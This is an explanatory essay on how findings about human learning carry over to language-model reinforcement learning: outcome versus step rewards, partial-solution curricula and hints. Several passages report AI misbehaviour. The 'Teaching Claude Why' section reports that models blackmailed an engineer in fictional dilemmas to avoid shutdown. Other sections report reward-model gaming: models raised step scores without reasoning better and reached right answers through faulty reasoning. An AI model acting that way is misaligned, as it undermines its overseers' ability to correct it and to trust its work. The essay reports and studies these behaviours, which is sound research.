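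Language models are usually closer to the second case, because the situation is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing a related training method. When each token counts as a choice, their condition amounts to requiring good coverage of whole solutions.

Emadi instead groups texts by meaning, so that "therefore x = 5" and "thus x equals 5" count as the same state. Different paths can then merge, but merging also hides where they came from. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and at each step it has a 5% chance of switching from one to the other. A good step then raises the chance of finishing on track, compared with a bad one, by

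$$(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^k = 0.9^k$$

where k is the number of steps left. With 20 steps left, the difference is about 12 percentage points. With 50 left, it is only half a point, and it would take tens of thousands of attempts to detect.

In general, the number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2\,\eta^{k}}$$

Δ² measures how much a good and a bad step differ at first, and η is the share of that difference that remains after each later step. In Emadi's example, with Δ² = 0.1 and a million attempts, final outcomes can show whether a step was good up to about 110 steps from the end if η is 0.9, but only up to about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the attempts adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9.

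The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues assume that C stays manageable, while in Emadi's setting C grows exponentially with length. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that outcome rewards are almost as good as process rewards when coverage is good, but that on some other problems they need exponentially more data.

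Another difference is that Jia and colleagues ask whether a learner can find a good way of solving problems, while Emadi asks whether it can tell if one particular early step was good. In the on-track example, a bad step 50 steps from the end is hard to detect because the solution will probably have recovered by the end, so missing it does little harm. Early errors matter more if a solution can never recover from them. In that case, long solutions rarely succeed until the model is reliable at nearly every step, so answer rewards give it little to learn from.

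If the signal fades, a developer may not have to label every step. Emadi shows that a check partway through shortens the distance the signal has to travel, and that evenly spaced checks are best when the signal fades at a constant rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) similarly shows that when feedback is yes-or-no and covers stretches of a task, learning gets exponentially harder as the stretches get longer.

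This theory also helps explain how R1-Zero could learn from rewards for final answers on problems that took thousands of tokens to solve. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that, with outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts needed can grow in proportion to how poorly the starting model covers good complete solutions. A model that already solves a problem in 15.6% of its attempts covers those solutions well, even if they are long. To succeed every time, it would have to write correct solutions only about six times as often, and a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success about 93% of the time. If the model never succeeds, a developer needs step scores or some other help, such as starting the model partway through a correct solution.

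## Language models trained with partial solutions that are gradually withdrawn

Starting a model partway through a correct solution helps because every step it has to write itself lowers its chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A full attempt then succeeds with probability

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

so a reward for the final answer almost never arrives. If the developer supplies the first eight steps, the model has only two left to write, and it succeeds once in four attempts.

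When a training method compares a group of attempts, the model learns nothing if all of them fail. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is about 1.6% when the model has to write the full solution, and 99% when eight of the steps are supplied.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, use this reasoning to argue for working backward. The model first practices only the last step, which takes about two attempts per success. Once it has learned that step, the developer hides the ninth step too, and the model again has only one unfamiliar step to get right. Repeating this process replaces one very long search with ten short ones. The model doesn't have to master each step completely. If it gets each of the last nine steps right 90% of the time and the first step right half the time, it succeeds in about one full attempt in five.

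### Starting near the end of a solution

Xi and colleagues tried this with language models in 2024 and called it reverse curriculum reinforcement learning. Their method, R³, needs a correct worked solution to every training problem. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. Choose about five or six cutting points in each solution, at line breaks if there are any.
2. Show the model the problem and the solution up to the last cut, and have it write the rest.
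3. Reward it if the final answer is right. (In mathematics, a wrong number also earns a small reward.)
4. After some training, move back to the previous cut and repeat, until the model starts from the problem alone.

Backward fading uses the same order. R³ rewards only final answers, but comparing the model's success from different starting points can show which step is hard for it, much as the continuations of Ben's solution showed where he went wrong.

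Xi and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of problems in mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and first trained it to imitate the worked solutions.

| Training after imitation | Average on eight tests | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 41.6% |
| Outcome rewards, starting from the problem alone | 61.5% | 44.7% |
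| Outcome rewards, starting point moved back in stages | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| Outcome rewards, all starting points mixed together | 65.6% | 50.5% |

Moving the starting point back in stages brought only 1.3 points of the 4.1-point gain over ordinary outcome rewards. Accuracy dropped sharply when training moved from one stage to the next, perhaps because the model had overfitted to the easy completions. The final version of R³ therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training instead of gradually withdrawing the partial solutions.

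The mixed version also beat ordinary outcome rewards by 3.2 to 5.8 points when three models solved GSM8K problems by writing short programs. Leaving out the starting points furthest from the answer hurt performance most, and leaving out the easiest ones made little difference. Practice on the last step alone may add little for a model that has already imitated full solutions.

Researchers still use the reverse order for longer tasks. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) trains agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. The model starts from a point late in the record of a successful attempt, and the starting point moves earlier until the model can handle most tasks from the beginning.

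### Hints only where every attempt fails

R³ gives partial solutions even for problems that the model can already solve, but later methods often save the help for problems where it fails. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method modeled on classroom scaffolding. The model gets no help for the first 15% of training, because many early failures disappear with practice. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the program adds hints until an attempt succeeds. Like the hints in Andes, they go from general to specific: the concept or formula, then a plan, then a concrete calculation. For the problem about Jonathan's photos, they might be "independent events", "find the chance that each thing goes right, then combine them" and "1 − 0.4 = 0.6".

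The successful attempt replaces one of the failed ones, so the model can learn from the group again. The method needs no schedule for removing hints, because they stop as soon as the model solves the problem by itself.

A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 50.9% on seven tests when trained with hints and 45.2% when trained with ordinary outcome rewards. Four other models gained between 2.7 and 3.9 points. The biggest gain on a single test, from 30.0% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, amounts to four more problems out of 30, so the averages are more reliable.

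A weakness of these methods is that they make good solutions more likely when a hint is present, but the tests contain no hints. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to fix this by training a second model to write the hints. This model sees a failed attempt and a reference solution, and its hints score well if they lead to some successes and if the learning is likely to transfer to the original problem. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hints only when the model would otherwise learn nothing from a problem, and varies how much they reveal.

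Hints have also reached very large models. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Baidu trained its trillion-parameter model with the opening part of a reference line of reasoning attached to problems. The share of the reasoning shown at training step t is

$$p_t = p_0\, e^{-\gamma t s}$$

where p₀ is the share at the start, γ sets how fast it shrinks, and s is the model's success rate on that problem before reinforcement learning. Suppose γt has reached 3. A problem that the model always solved now comes with 5% of its original hint, and one that it solved a fifth of the time still has 55%. If it never solved the problem, s is zero, and by this formula the hint never shrinks at all. The report calls the method adaptive, but the formula uses only what the model could do before this training, much as a teacher might set each student's schedule from a pretest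 and never revise it.

### Fixed and adaptive withdrawal

AdaBack, a method from Amani and colleagues, adjusts its help to the model's progress. It shows the model the first part of a solution and averages the reward over several attempts. If the average reaches a set level, such as half of the attempts being right, AdaBack shows less of that solution next time. Otherwise it shows more. In this way it searches for the least help that still lets the model succeed often.

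The researchers compared AdaBack with the mixed version of R³, using the same worked solutions and rewards and two sizes of Llama model:

| Test, from easiest to hardest | 1 billion parameters, mixed | 1 billion parameters, adaptive | 3 billion parameters, mixed | 3 billion parameters, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.5% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 73.3% |
| MATH | 7.8% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 19.1% |
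| DeepScaleR | 6.6% | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |

Adaptive withdrawal had an advantage only on the harder problems. Amani and colleagues think R³ did well on GSM8K because its solutions have one step per line and are easy to cut between steps, whereas AdaBack cuts them anywhere. In harder datasets, the solutions are messier and the problems vary more, so cutting them all the same way works less well. The researchers also cite theoretical work suggesting that going from easy to hard helps most when easy examples are rare.

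AdaBack had a much larger advantage on an artificial task. The model received 16 binary digits and had to write 16 pairs of digits. It could choose the first digit of each pair freely, but the second had to follow from the first, the input and the previous pair. Random digits would satisfy all the rules once in 65,536 attempts. With AdaBack, the smaller model learned the task in under 700 training steps. With R³, the average reward was still only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 steps. With ordinary outcome rewards, the model learned only the correct format. The researchers designed the task to make full attempts almost always fail, so the advantage should be smaller on real mathematics, as the table suggests.

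Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, compared three schedules on problems that a model almost never solves. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it failed every time on 147 of them. After a full run of ordinary outcome rewards, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of these. Showing the starting model part of a solution by a stronger model made a large difference:

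| Share of the solution shown | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| A quarter | 34% |
| Half | 54% |
| Three quarters | 72% |
| All | 85% |

Zhu and Han then trained the model on 128 of these problems. One schedule was a fixed mixture like that of R³, and another was AdaBack. Their own method sets a maximum number of steps to show for each problem, starting with the whole solution. On each visit, the program shows a random number of steps up to the maximum. If at least half the attempts succeed, that number becomes the new maximum. Otherwise the maximum stays the same, so the program never restores help it has removed.

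They also trained a smaller model the same way. The table shows average scores on nine tests in mathematics and science, and how often the larger model practiced without any hint.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters | Practice without hints late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 22.9% | |
| 2,000 problems, no hints | 44.3% | 31.3% | 100% |
| 128 problems, fixed mixture | 45.2% | 30.6% | 20% |
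| 128 problems, AdaBack | 45.8% | 32.8% | about 40% |
| 128 problems, maximum that only falls | 47.3% | 34.0% | about 60% |

Both adaptive schedules did better than the fixed mixture, but they also gave the model more practice without hints, and scores rose with the amount of that practice across all three schedules. The benefit may therefore come from solving more problems unaided rather than from matching the help to the model's progress. A fixed schedule that gradually raised unaided practice to 60% would separate the two explanations. The results for the engineering students have the same problem, because students whose help faded slowly also saw more worked steps.

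Training on 128 problems also takes more resources than the small number implies, since finding them took 128,000 attempts and the hints came from a much larger model. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn as much from a few very hard problems with help as from a large, mixed collection without it.

A schedule can also specify which parts of the solution to remove first. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, had a strong model divide each solution into pieces and score them by how hard they are to think of and how much depends on them. The training program starts with the most important pieces as hints. Each time the model has made a set number of attempts at a problem, the program removes the least important remaining hint, whether or not the model is succeeding. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 55.5% to 62.6%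 on average across six tests, though some of that gain may come from the extra reinforcement learning.

### Help that is never withdrawn

Models may not need gradual withdrawal. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they found the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They then trained the model on each problem with and without this opening, in equal proportions, and never shortened the opening. This is more like alternating worked examples with problems than like fading.

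| Training problems | Hard training problems solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard problems, with and without the opening | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard problems and 1,000 easier ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| The same, with and without the opening for hard problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

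Ordinary outcome rewards worked surprisingly well when the model trained only on the hard problems. A model that fails a problem 128 times may still solve it occasionally over a long training run, and it can build on those successes. Partial solutions made a much bigger difference when the training set also contained easier problems. Without partial solutions, the model kept improving on the easier problems but made little progress on the hard ones.

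How the model used the opening also mattered. In one version, the researchers told it to continue without repeating or rephrasing anything it had been given. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, much as the students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did better with help and worse alone.

Qu and colleagues think that when the model goes back over the steps it was given, it can practice from points closer to the start of the problem, which it can later reach by itself. They argue that models that check and revise their work therefore don't need an adaptive schedule. Their results show that a fixed amount of help can work, but they don't rule out that gradual withdrawal would work better. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also trains on problems with and without solution openings, and never trains the model to reproduce the openings.

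### Whether stronger models gain less from help

If models show expertise reversal, the same partial solutions should help weak models and hold back strong ones. Amani and colleagues trained two sizes of model on the same problems, so their results allow a rough check. In the comparison below, both models first imitated full solutions, then trained with outcome rewards, either without further help or with partial solutions from AdaBack.

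| Test | Smaller model, without and with partial solutions | Larger model, without and with partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 7.1%, 9.5% | 9.1%, 12.5% |
| MATH | 7.4%, 9.5% | 17.7%, 19.9% |
| GSM8K | 36.7%, 43.2% | 72.7%, 70.7% |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 14.4%, 24.5% | 45.4%, 49.9% |
| GSM8K, two problems joined | 6.9%, 11.3% | 42.7%, 42.2% |

On the three versions of GSM8K, where the larger model was already far ahead, it gained less than the smaller one or lost slightly. On the other two tests, where both models were weak, they gained about equally. This fits the idea that help becomes less useful as a learner improves. But GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a two-point drop could easily be chance and is not good evidence that help does harm. In other runs, AdaBack brought no benefit when a model quickly learned to solve nearly all of its training problems.

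AdaBack is also a poor test of whether help can do harm, because it withdraws help as soon as a model does well. A better test would give weak and strong models the same fixed amount of help and compare each with a similar model trained without help.

Some kinds of help may suit stronger models better. In Zhu and Han's experiment, the small model failed all eight attempts on 15% of the problems even when it could read the whole solution. Qu and colleagues expect partial solutions to work best for models that are good at following instructions. Beginners in the Why2 experiments similarly struggled with written explanations that assumed they had taken a physics course.

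Training a capable model to imitate full solutions did the clearest harm, lowering its score on the 2025 AIME from 48.1% to 33.9% in Qu and colleagues' experiment. In Zhu and Han's experiment, imitating full solutions raised a weaker model's average score from 36.8% to 39.8%. Together, these results look like expertise reversal, but the tests also differed, and the stronger model imitated solutions written by people while the weaker one imitated solutions written by another model.

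Qu and colleagues blame the difference in style between human solutions and the model's own reasoning. Another result supports this explanation. The model's AIME score fell less, to 38.1%, when it imitated only the opening of a human solution, followed by a successful ending it had written itself. Imitation changes how the model writes its solutions, so the cause is probably different from the cognitive-load explanation for people, in which an unnecessary example takes up working memory. Imitation also left the model worse than before training, whereas the advanced learners in the human studies only learned less than they could have.

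### Predicting the reversal in imaginary students

*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) reports expertise reversal in a language model's predictions about students, not in the model's own learning. The researchers described 120 imaginary eighth-graders, each with two algebra skills rated from 1 to 5. They showed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, each student's ratings and eight practice problems. For half the students, four of the problems came with worked solutions. GPT-3.5 then estimated the student's chance of solving each problem on a test.

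It predicted that worked examples would help less skilled students but make no significant difference to more skilled ones. So even in these predictions, the advantage disappeared for more skilled students but did not reverse. The human experiment that the researchers followed, with 42 girls at a Sydney school, had the same result.

GPT-3.5 did not learn any algebra from the worked examples, so its predictions can't show how examples affect a model in training. Its training data probably also included work on expertise reversal, as the researchers acknowledge, although they used new materials and did not mention the effect to the model. They asked for predictions because the models they tried were poor at playing students. A model playing a fifth-grader might give a believable answer at first, but after a lesson it often answered the test question perfectly, despite how little the child was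 supposed to know.

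## Which causes of the human results are present in model training

Worked examples help beginners and partial solutions help weak models, but the two results may have different causes. Some of the human results come from the task. Hearing only that 8 is the wrong answer doesn't show Ben that his mistake was in the first sum, and it wouldn't show any other learner either. Other results come from the person. A correction may make Ben forget what he was about to do, or he may be too embarrassed to ask for help.

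Results caused by the task should carry over to models more readily than results caused by a human weakness, which carry over only if models share that weakness. Results caused by the task require little more than a learner that changes in response to feedback. The table applies this test to the main findings, though several of them probably have more than one cause.

| Human finding | Proposed cause | What it assumes about the learner | Do models fit? | What model experiments show |
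|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer feedback alone, some LISP students left exercises unsolved and scored lower | Task: a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed | It changes its steps in response to feedback | Yes | Step labels helped to pick out good solutions, but rewarding steps in training often added little |
| Pupils who heard only how accurate their count was often kept a slow method | Task: a right answer can hide a poor method | It repeats what succeeds | Yes | A model trained on answers alone often reached right answers through faulty reasoning |
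| Forecasters judged on their process were less accurate | Task: an evaluator can prefer a worse method | It works toward what the evaluator rewards | Yes, often more than people do | Models raised their step scores without reasoning better |
| Beginners learned more from worked examples than from unaided practice | Task: searching rarely reaches a solution | It can't yet solve the problem | Yes, on hard problems | Partial solutions let models solve problems they had always failed |
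| Worked steps held back advanced learners | Person: reading them takes up working memory | It can use only a little information at once | Partly | Stronger models sometimes gained less from help, without clear harm |
| Immediate correction disrupted some LISP students | Person: the message pushes a plan out of memory | It reads feedback in the middle of an attempt | Not with rewards | No direct test |
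| Feedback lowered the scores of children who had just learned a method | Person: being judged shakes their confidence | It reacts to being judged | No evidence that they do | No direct test |
| Students rarely asked for checks they needed | Person: beginners don't notice that they need help | It has to ask for help | Usually not | Programs that added hints after repeated failures raised scores |
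| Students who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did worse without it | Person: they let the chatbot do the work | It sees the help in practice and loses it later | Yes for hints, no for rewards | A model that had strategies in every prompt did worse than one that had none |
| Naming the principle behind each step improved far transfer | Person: explanations draw attention to the general rule | It can apply a general rule to new cases | Partly | Examples that gave reasons improved behavior more than examples that didn't |

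### How well the distinction holds

Causes that lie in the task seem to carry over to model training, as long as the training task has the same feature. In school mathematics, a bad method seldom gives a right answer, and feedback on methods helped little more than feedback on answers, both for the children and for the models that Uesato and colleagues trained. The difference is larger when the answer is a poor guide to the method, as in the Greek pupils' counting task.

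An evaluator who prefers a worse method can do more damage to a model than to a person. Forecasters judged on their process still saw how events turned out and could learn from that. A model trained only on step scores has no other source of correction, so training can push it toward anything that raises the score, even writing a whole solution as one very long step.

Some human weaknesses also enter model training through the people who teach the model. VanLehn compares tutoring students with teaching robots and software agents, and warns that a machine may not recognize a tutor's tactful pause or question as negative feedback. VanLehn also expects people to be good at spotting a machine's errors but poor at finding their cause, as they are when tutoring students. The machine may then have to invent its own test problems to find out what it has misunderstood. Marking the first wrong step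 only requires people to spot errors, which they do well.

Most other causes of the human results are absent from model training. VanLehn considers engagement arguably the most important factor in whether students succeed in class, and tutors help partly by keeping students working. A training program collects an attempt at every problem without such help. Because some of the benefit of tutoring has no counterpart in model training, effect sizes from schools are a poor guide to what step feedback alone could do for a model.

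A model also doesn't have to notice that it needs help, because a program can add a hint whenever all of the model's attempts fail. In a study that VanLehn cites, weaker students seemed to assume they had understood. Only 15% of their comments about their own understanding were negative, compared with 45% for successful students.

However, a human result can have a cause found only in people and still turn up in models for a different reason. *AutoScaffold* explains how too much help can hold back a strong model even if its memory has no limit. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group of attempts teaches the model nothing if all of them succeed, just as when all of them fail. With G attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

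$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

Suppose a hint raises a weak model's success rate from 1% to 50%, and a strong model's from 50% to 99%. With 16 attempts, the weak model's chance of getting a mix of successes and failures rises from 15% to almost 100%, while the strong model's falls from almost 100% to 15%. Like the advanced students, the strong model learns less than it would have without the hint, though it doesn't get worse at the task.

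### Whether models have anything like working memory

According to cognitive load theory, the harm to advanced learners comes from their limited working memory. Models seem at first to have no such limit, because a model can access any earlier word in its context, the text it is working from, and those words don't fade.

Yet models make mistakes that look like failures of memory. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) gave 15 models the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The test-taker sees a series of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People get worse as N grows, and they often wrongly accept a letter that matches one just before or after the right place. The models did the same. Their median sensitivity, a score on which 0 means guessing, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, they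 typically accepted 79% of the letters whose match was one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

The models retained the letters but made errors in using them because the other letters interfered. When the models missed a true match, the parts of the network that mattered most for the task were usually attending to the right place. When they accepted a match that was one place off, Gong could usually still read its true position from the model's internal activity. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised sensitivity by a median of 0.60, while sharpening the model's attention raised it by a median of only 0.05, even at the better of two settings.

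Interference also affects much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and found that they retrieved the right item less often as interference increased.

Some psychologists also explain the limit on human working memory as competition between items that are all still available, so the resemblance may be more than superficial. But when Gong trained small two-layer models on the N-back task alone, their performance did not decline as N grew. The limit therefore isn't inherent in this kind of network, and a model trained on a task may not show the limit on that task.

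The layout of a problem also affects models. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same problems in easier and harder forms. Mixing the sentences of several word problems lowered accuracy on the one being scored from 89.5% to 55.1%. But asking the models to remember three words while they solved a word problem barely changed accuracy (88.3% without the words and 88.5% with them). If the models had a very small memory store, accuracy should have dropped, although three words is a light load for people too.

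Gupta and colleagues also found that extra material did more harm when it resembled the problem but suggested a different operation or rule. This could matter for worked solutions, since a developer may show a strong model a solution that uses a different method from its own. The model would then have two competing methods, like the advanced student who has to reconcile an example with the steps she would have taken.

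But these experiments measured how well models answer, not how much they learn. To support the cognitive-load explanation, an experiment would have to show that an unnecessary solution in the prompt leaves a strong model less able after training, and rule out the simpler explanation that the solution made every attempt succeed. The cognitive-load explanation hardly applies to process rewards, because the scores aren't in the text the model reads.

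### Whether models come to depend on feedback

For the same reason, a model can't come to rely on seeing its reward, but it could come to rely on written comments, which it reads before it tries again.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, an 8-billion-parameter model attempted a problem, read a comment from a much larger model, and tried again. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded both attempts. The researchers tested only the model's first attempts, since users usually want a good answer without having to correct the model.

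On one kind of logic puzzle, a model trained with comments solved 35.2% at the first attempt, while a model trained without them solved 37.3%. On shortest-path puzzles, the scores were 38.4% and 38.5%. The models trained with comments had mostly learned to use comments well rather than to solve puzzles without them. But on a third kind of puzzle, training with comments raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% without them, so corrections can sometimes become a lasting skill even under ordinary training.

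The researchers got much better results by training the model to produce its improved second attempt from the original problem alone. A student could do something similar by putting the corrections away and solving the problem again. After this training, the model solved 80.2% of the logic puzzles at the first attempt. A version that also learned to predict the comments solved 88.0%.

Ordinary training with comments mostly failed to help, but constant hints can do harm. In one *AutoScaffold* experiment, a small model practiced household tasks in a simulation while a larger model wrote strategies for it. When the strategies appeared in at most half of the practice groups, the small model succeeded on 93.9% of tasks when later tested without them, compared with 86.7% for a model that never received strategies. When they appeared in every group, the small model did worse than the one that never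 received them.

A fixed set of strategies from an earlier project also left the model 8.1 points behind the one without strategies. The quality of the advice may explain this more than the fact that it never changed. When the larger model's strategies were used in training without first being tested on separate tasks, success fell to 79.8%, almost as low as with the fixed set.

People and models come to depend on hints for different reasons. Students who asked a chatbot for the answer skipped the work that the exam would require. A model given a hint still writes its own attempt, but training makes good attempts more likely when the hint is present, and not necessarily when it is absent. Practice without help is a sensible remedy for both.

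### Whether explanations help in new situations

In the probability lessons, asking students to name the principle behind each step improved far transfer, which fading alone had not reliably done. The most direct test of a similar idea in models used ethics rather than mathematics.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that AI models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to eliminate this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%.

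They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, this time with instructions to think carefully about ethics and act openly, and removed the instructions before training. The model in these responses still did the right thing, but it now tended to explain why. After training on them, Claude misbehaved in about 3% of the tests.

In another set of examples, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. These were much less like the test, in which Claude itself had to act, using software tools. Yet 3 million tokens of advice lowered the rate as much as about 85 million tokens of the more similar examples. Claude also behaved better in a broader set of automated checks.

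Training on general principles helped even without examples of the test situation. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on fictional stories about AI systems acting well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still well short of mastery. VanLehn writes that students rarely master a skill from an explanation alone and expects the same of machines.

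It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its principles more closely. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, not far below the original 22%. Yet the first drafts presumably contained reasons too, since they came from a model told to follow the same principles. The rewriting may have helped by improving the reasons or by improving something else. Training on the same recommendations with and without reasons would be a cleaner test.

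Claude may also have learned a useful habit instead of a principle. In a sample response after training, it lists five options and rejects blackmail as unethical before it decides what to do. Making it act without writing anything first would show how much of the improvement depends on this habit.

In both cases, the reasons were part of examples the model was given to imitate. Such examples resemble worked examples with explanations more than feedback on a learner's own steps, so the results are not direct evidence for process rewards, which contain no reasons.

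Comments on a model's own attempts seem to help less when the test differs from the practice problems. In the experiments with written comments, the best method raised first-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 88.0% on the logic puzzles, where the test puzzles were much like those in training. On a mathematics test less like the training problems, accuracy rose only from 52.6% to 56.7%.

### The case against any transfer

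One could still doubt that we can learn much about training models from studies of people. The children in the equation experiments practiced on 12 problems. A model may make millions of attempts, so a signal too faint for a child to notice can still add up. A developer can also score a step by running the model from the same point hundreds of times, which reduces the need for a teacher to judge that step. Finally, a reward is a number used to adjust the model's parameters directly, so the model doesn't have to understand the feedback, remember it or decide to act on it. Much of the human research is about how people do those things.

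Advice from human research can also fail when applied to models. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) tested an extra step that makes people better teachers. The models carried out the step as intended, but it did not reliably improve their teaching, and some of them taught worse. The experiment studied models as teachers, not learners, but it is relevant to training methods in which one model writes hints for another.

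One reply is that the differences between people and models usually change the size of an effect, not its direction. More attempts make a faint signal clearer, but they don't change what earns the reward. If Cara's rule works on every training problem, a model rewarded for it a million times will use it more. Replay is a way to get step feedback, so its usefulness counts in favor of such feedback.

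The content of written comments also still matters when a model has a way to learn from it. When the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the model that trained on its own second attempts did worse. People also learn more from explanations than from being told only whether they were right.

Theory supports the reply up to a point. Jia and colleagues prove that, with good coverage, outcome supervision need not take exponentially more data than process supervision. Without such conditions, the difference can become large enough to determine what a model can learn at all. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* constructs a two-step task in which the data needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. Doubling that number multiplies the data sufficient with step rewards by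 about four, but it roughly squares the minimum needed with outcome rewards, so even millions of attempts would soon be too few.

The reply fails in other cases because the effect disappears or changes direction. Children who heard that their answers were wrong tried new methods, but a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If being judged held back the children who already had a method, there is no reason to expect it to hold back a model.

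The reply fails most seriously when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose a tutor and a reward model both approve a kind of bad step that turns up once in a thousand attempts. A student who works through 20 exercises has about a 2% chance of writing it. A model that makes a million attempts will write it about a thousand times even if the rate stays the same, and each approval raises the rate. An error that hardly affects the student can therefore make step feedback harmful to the model.
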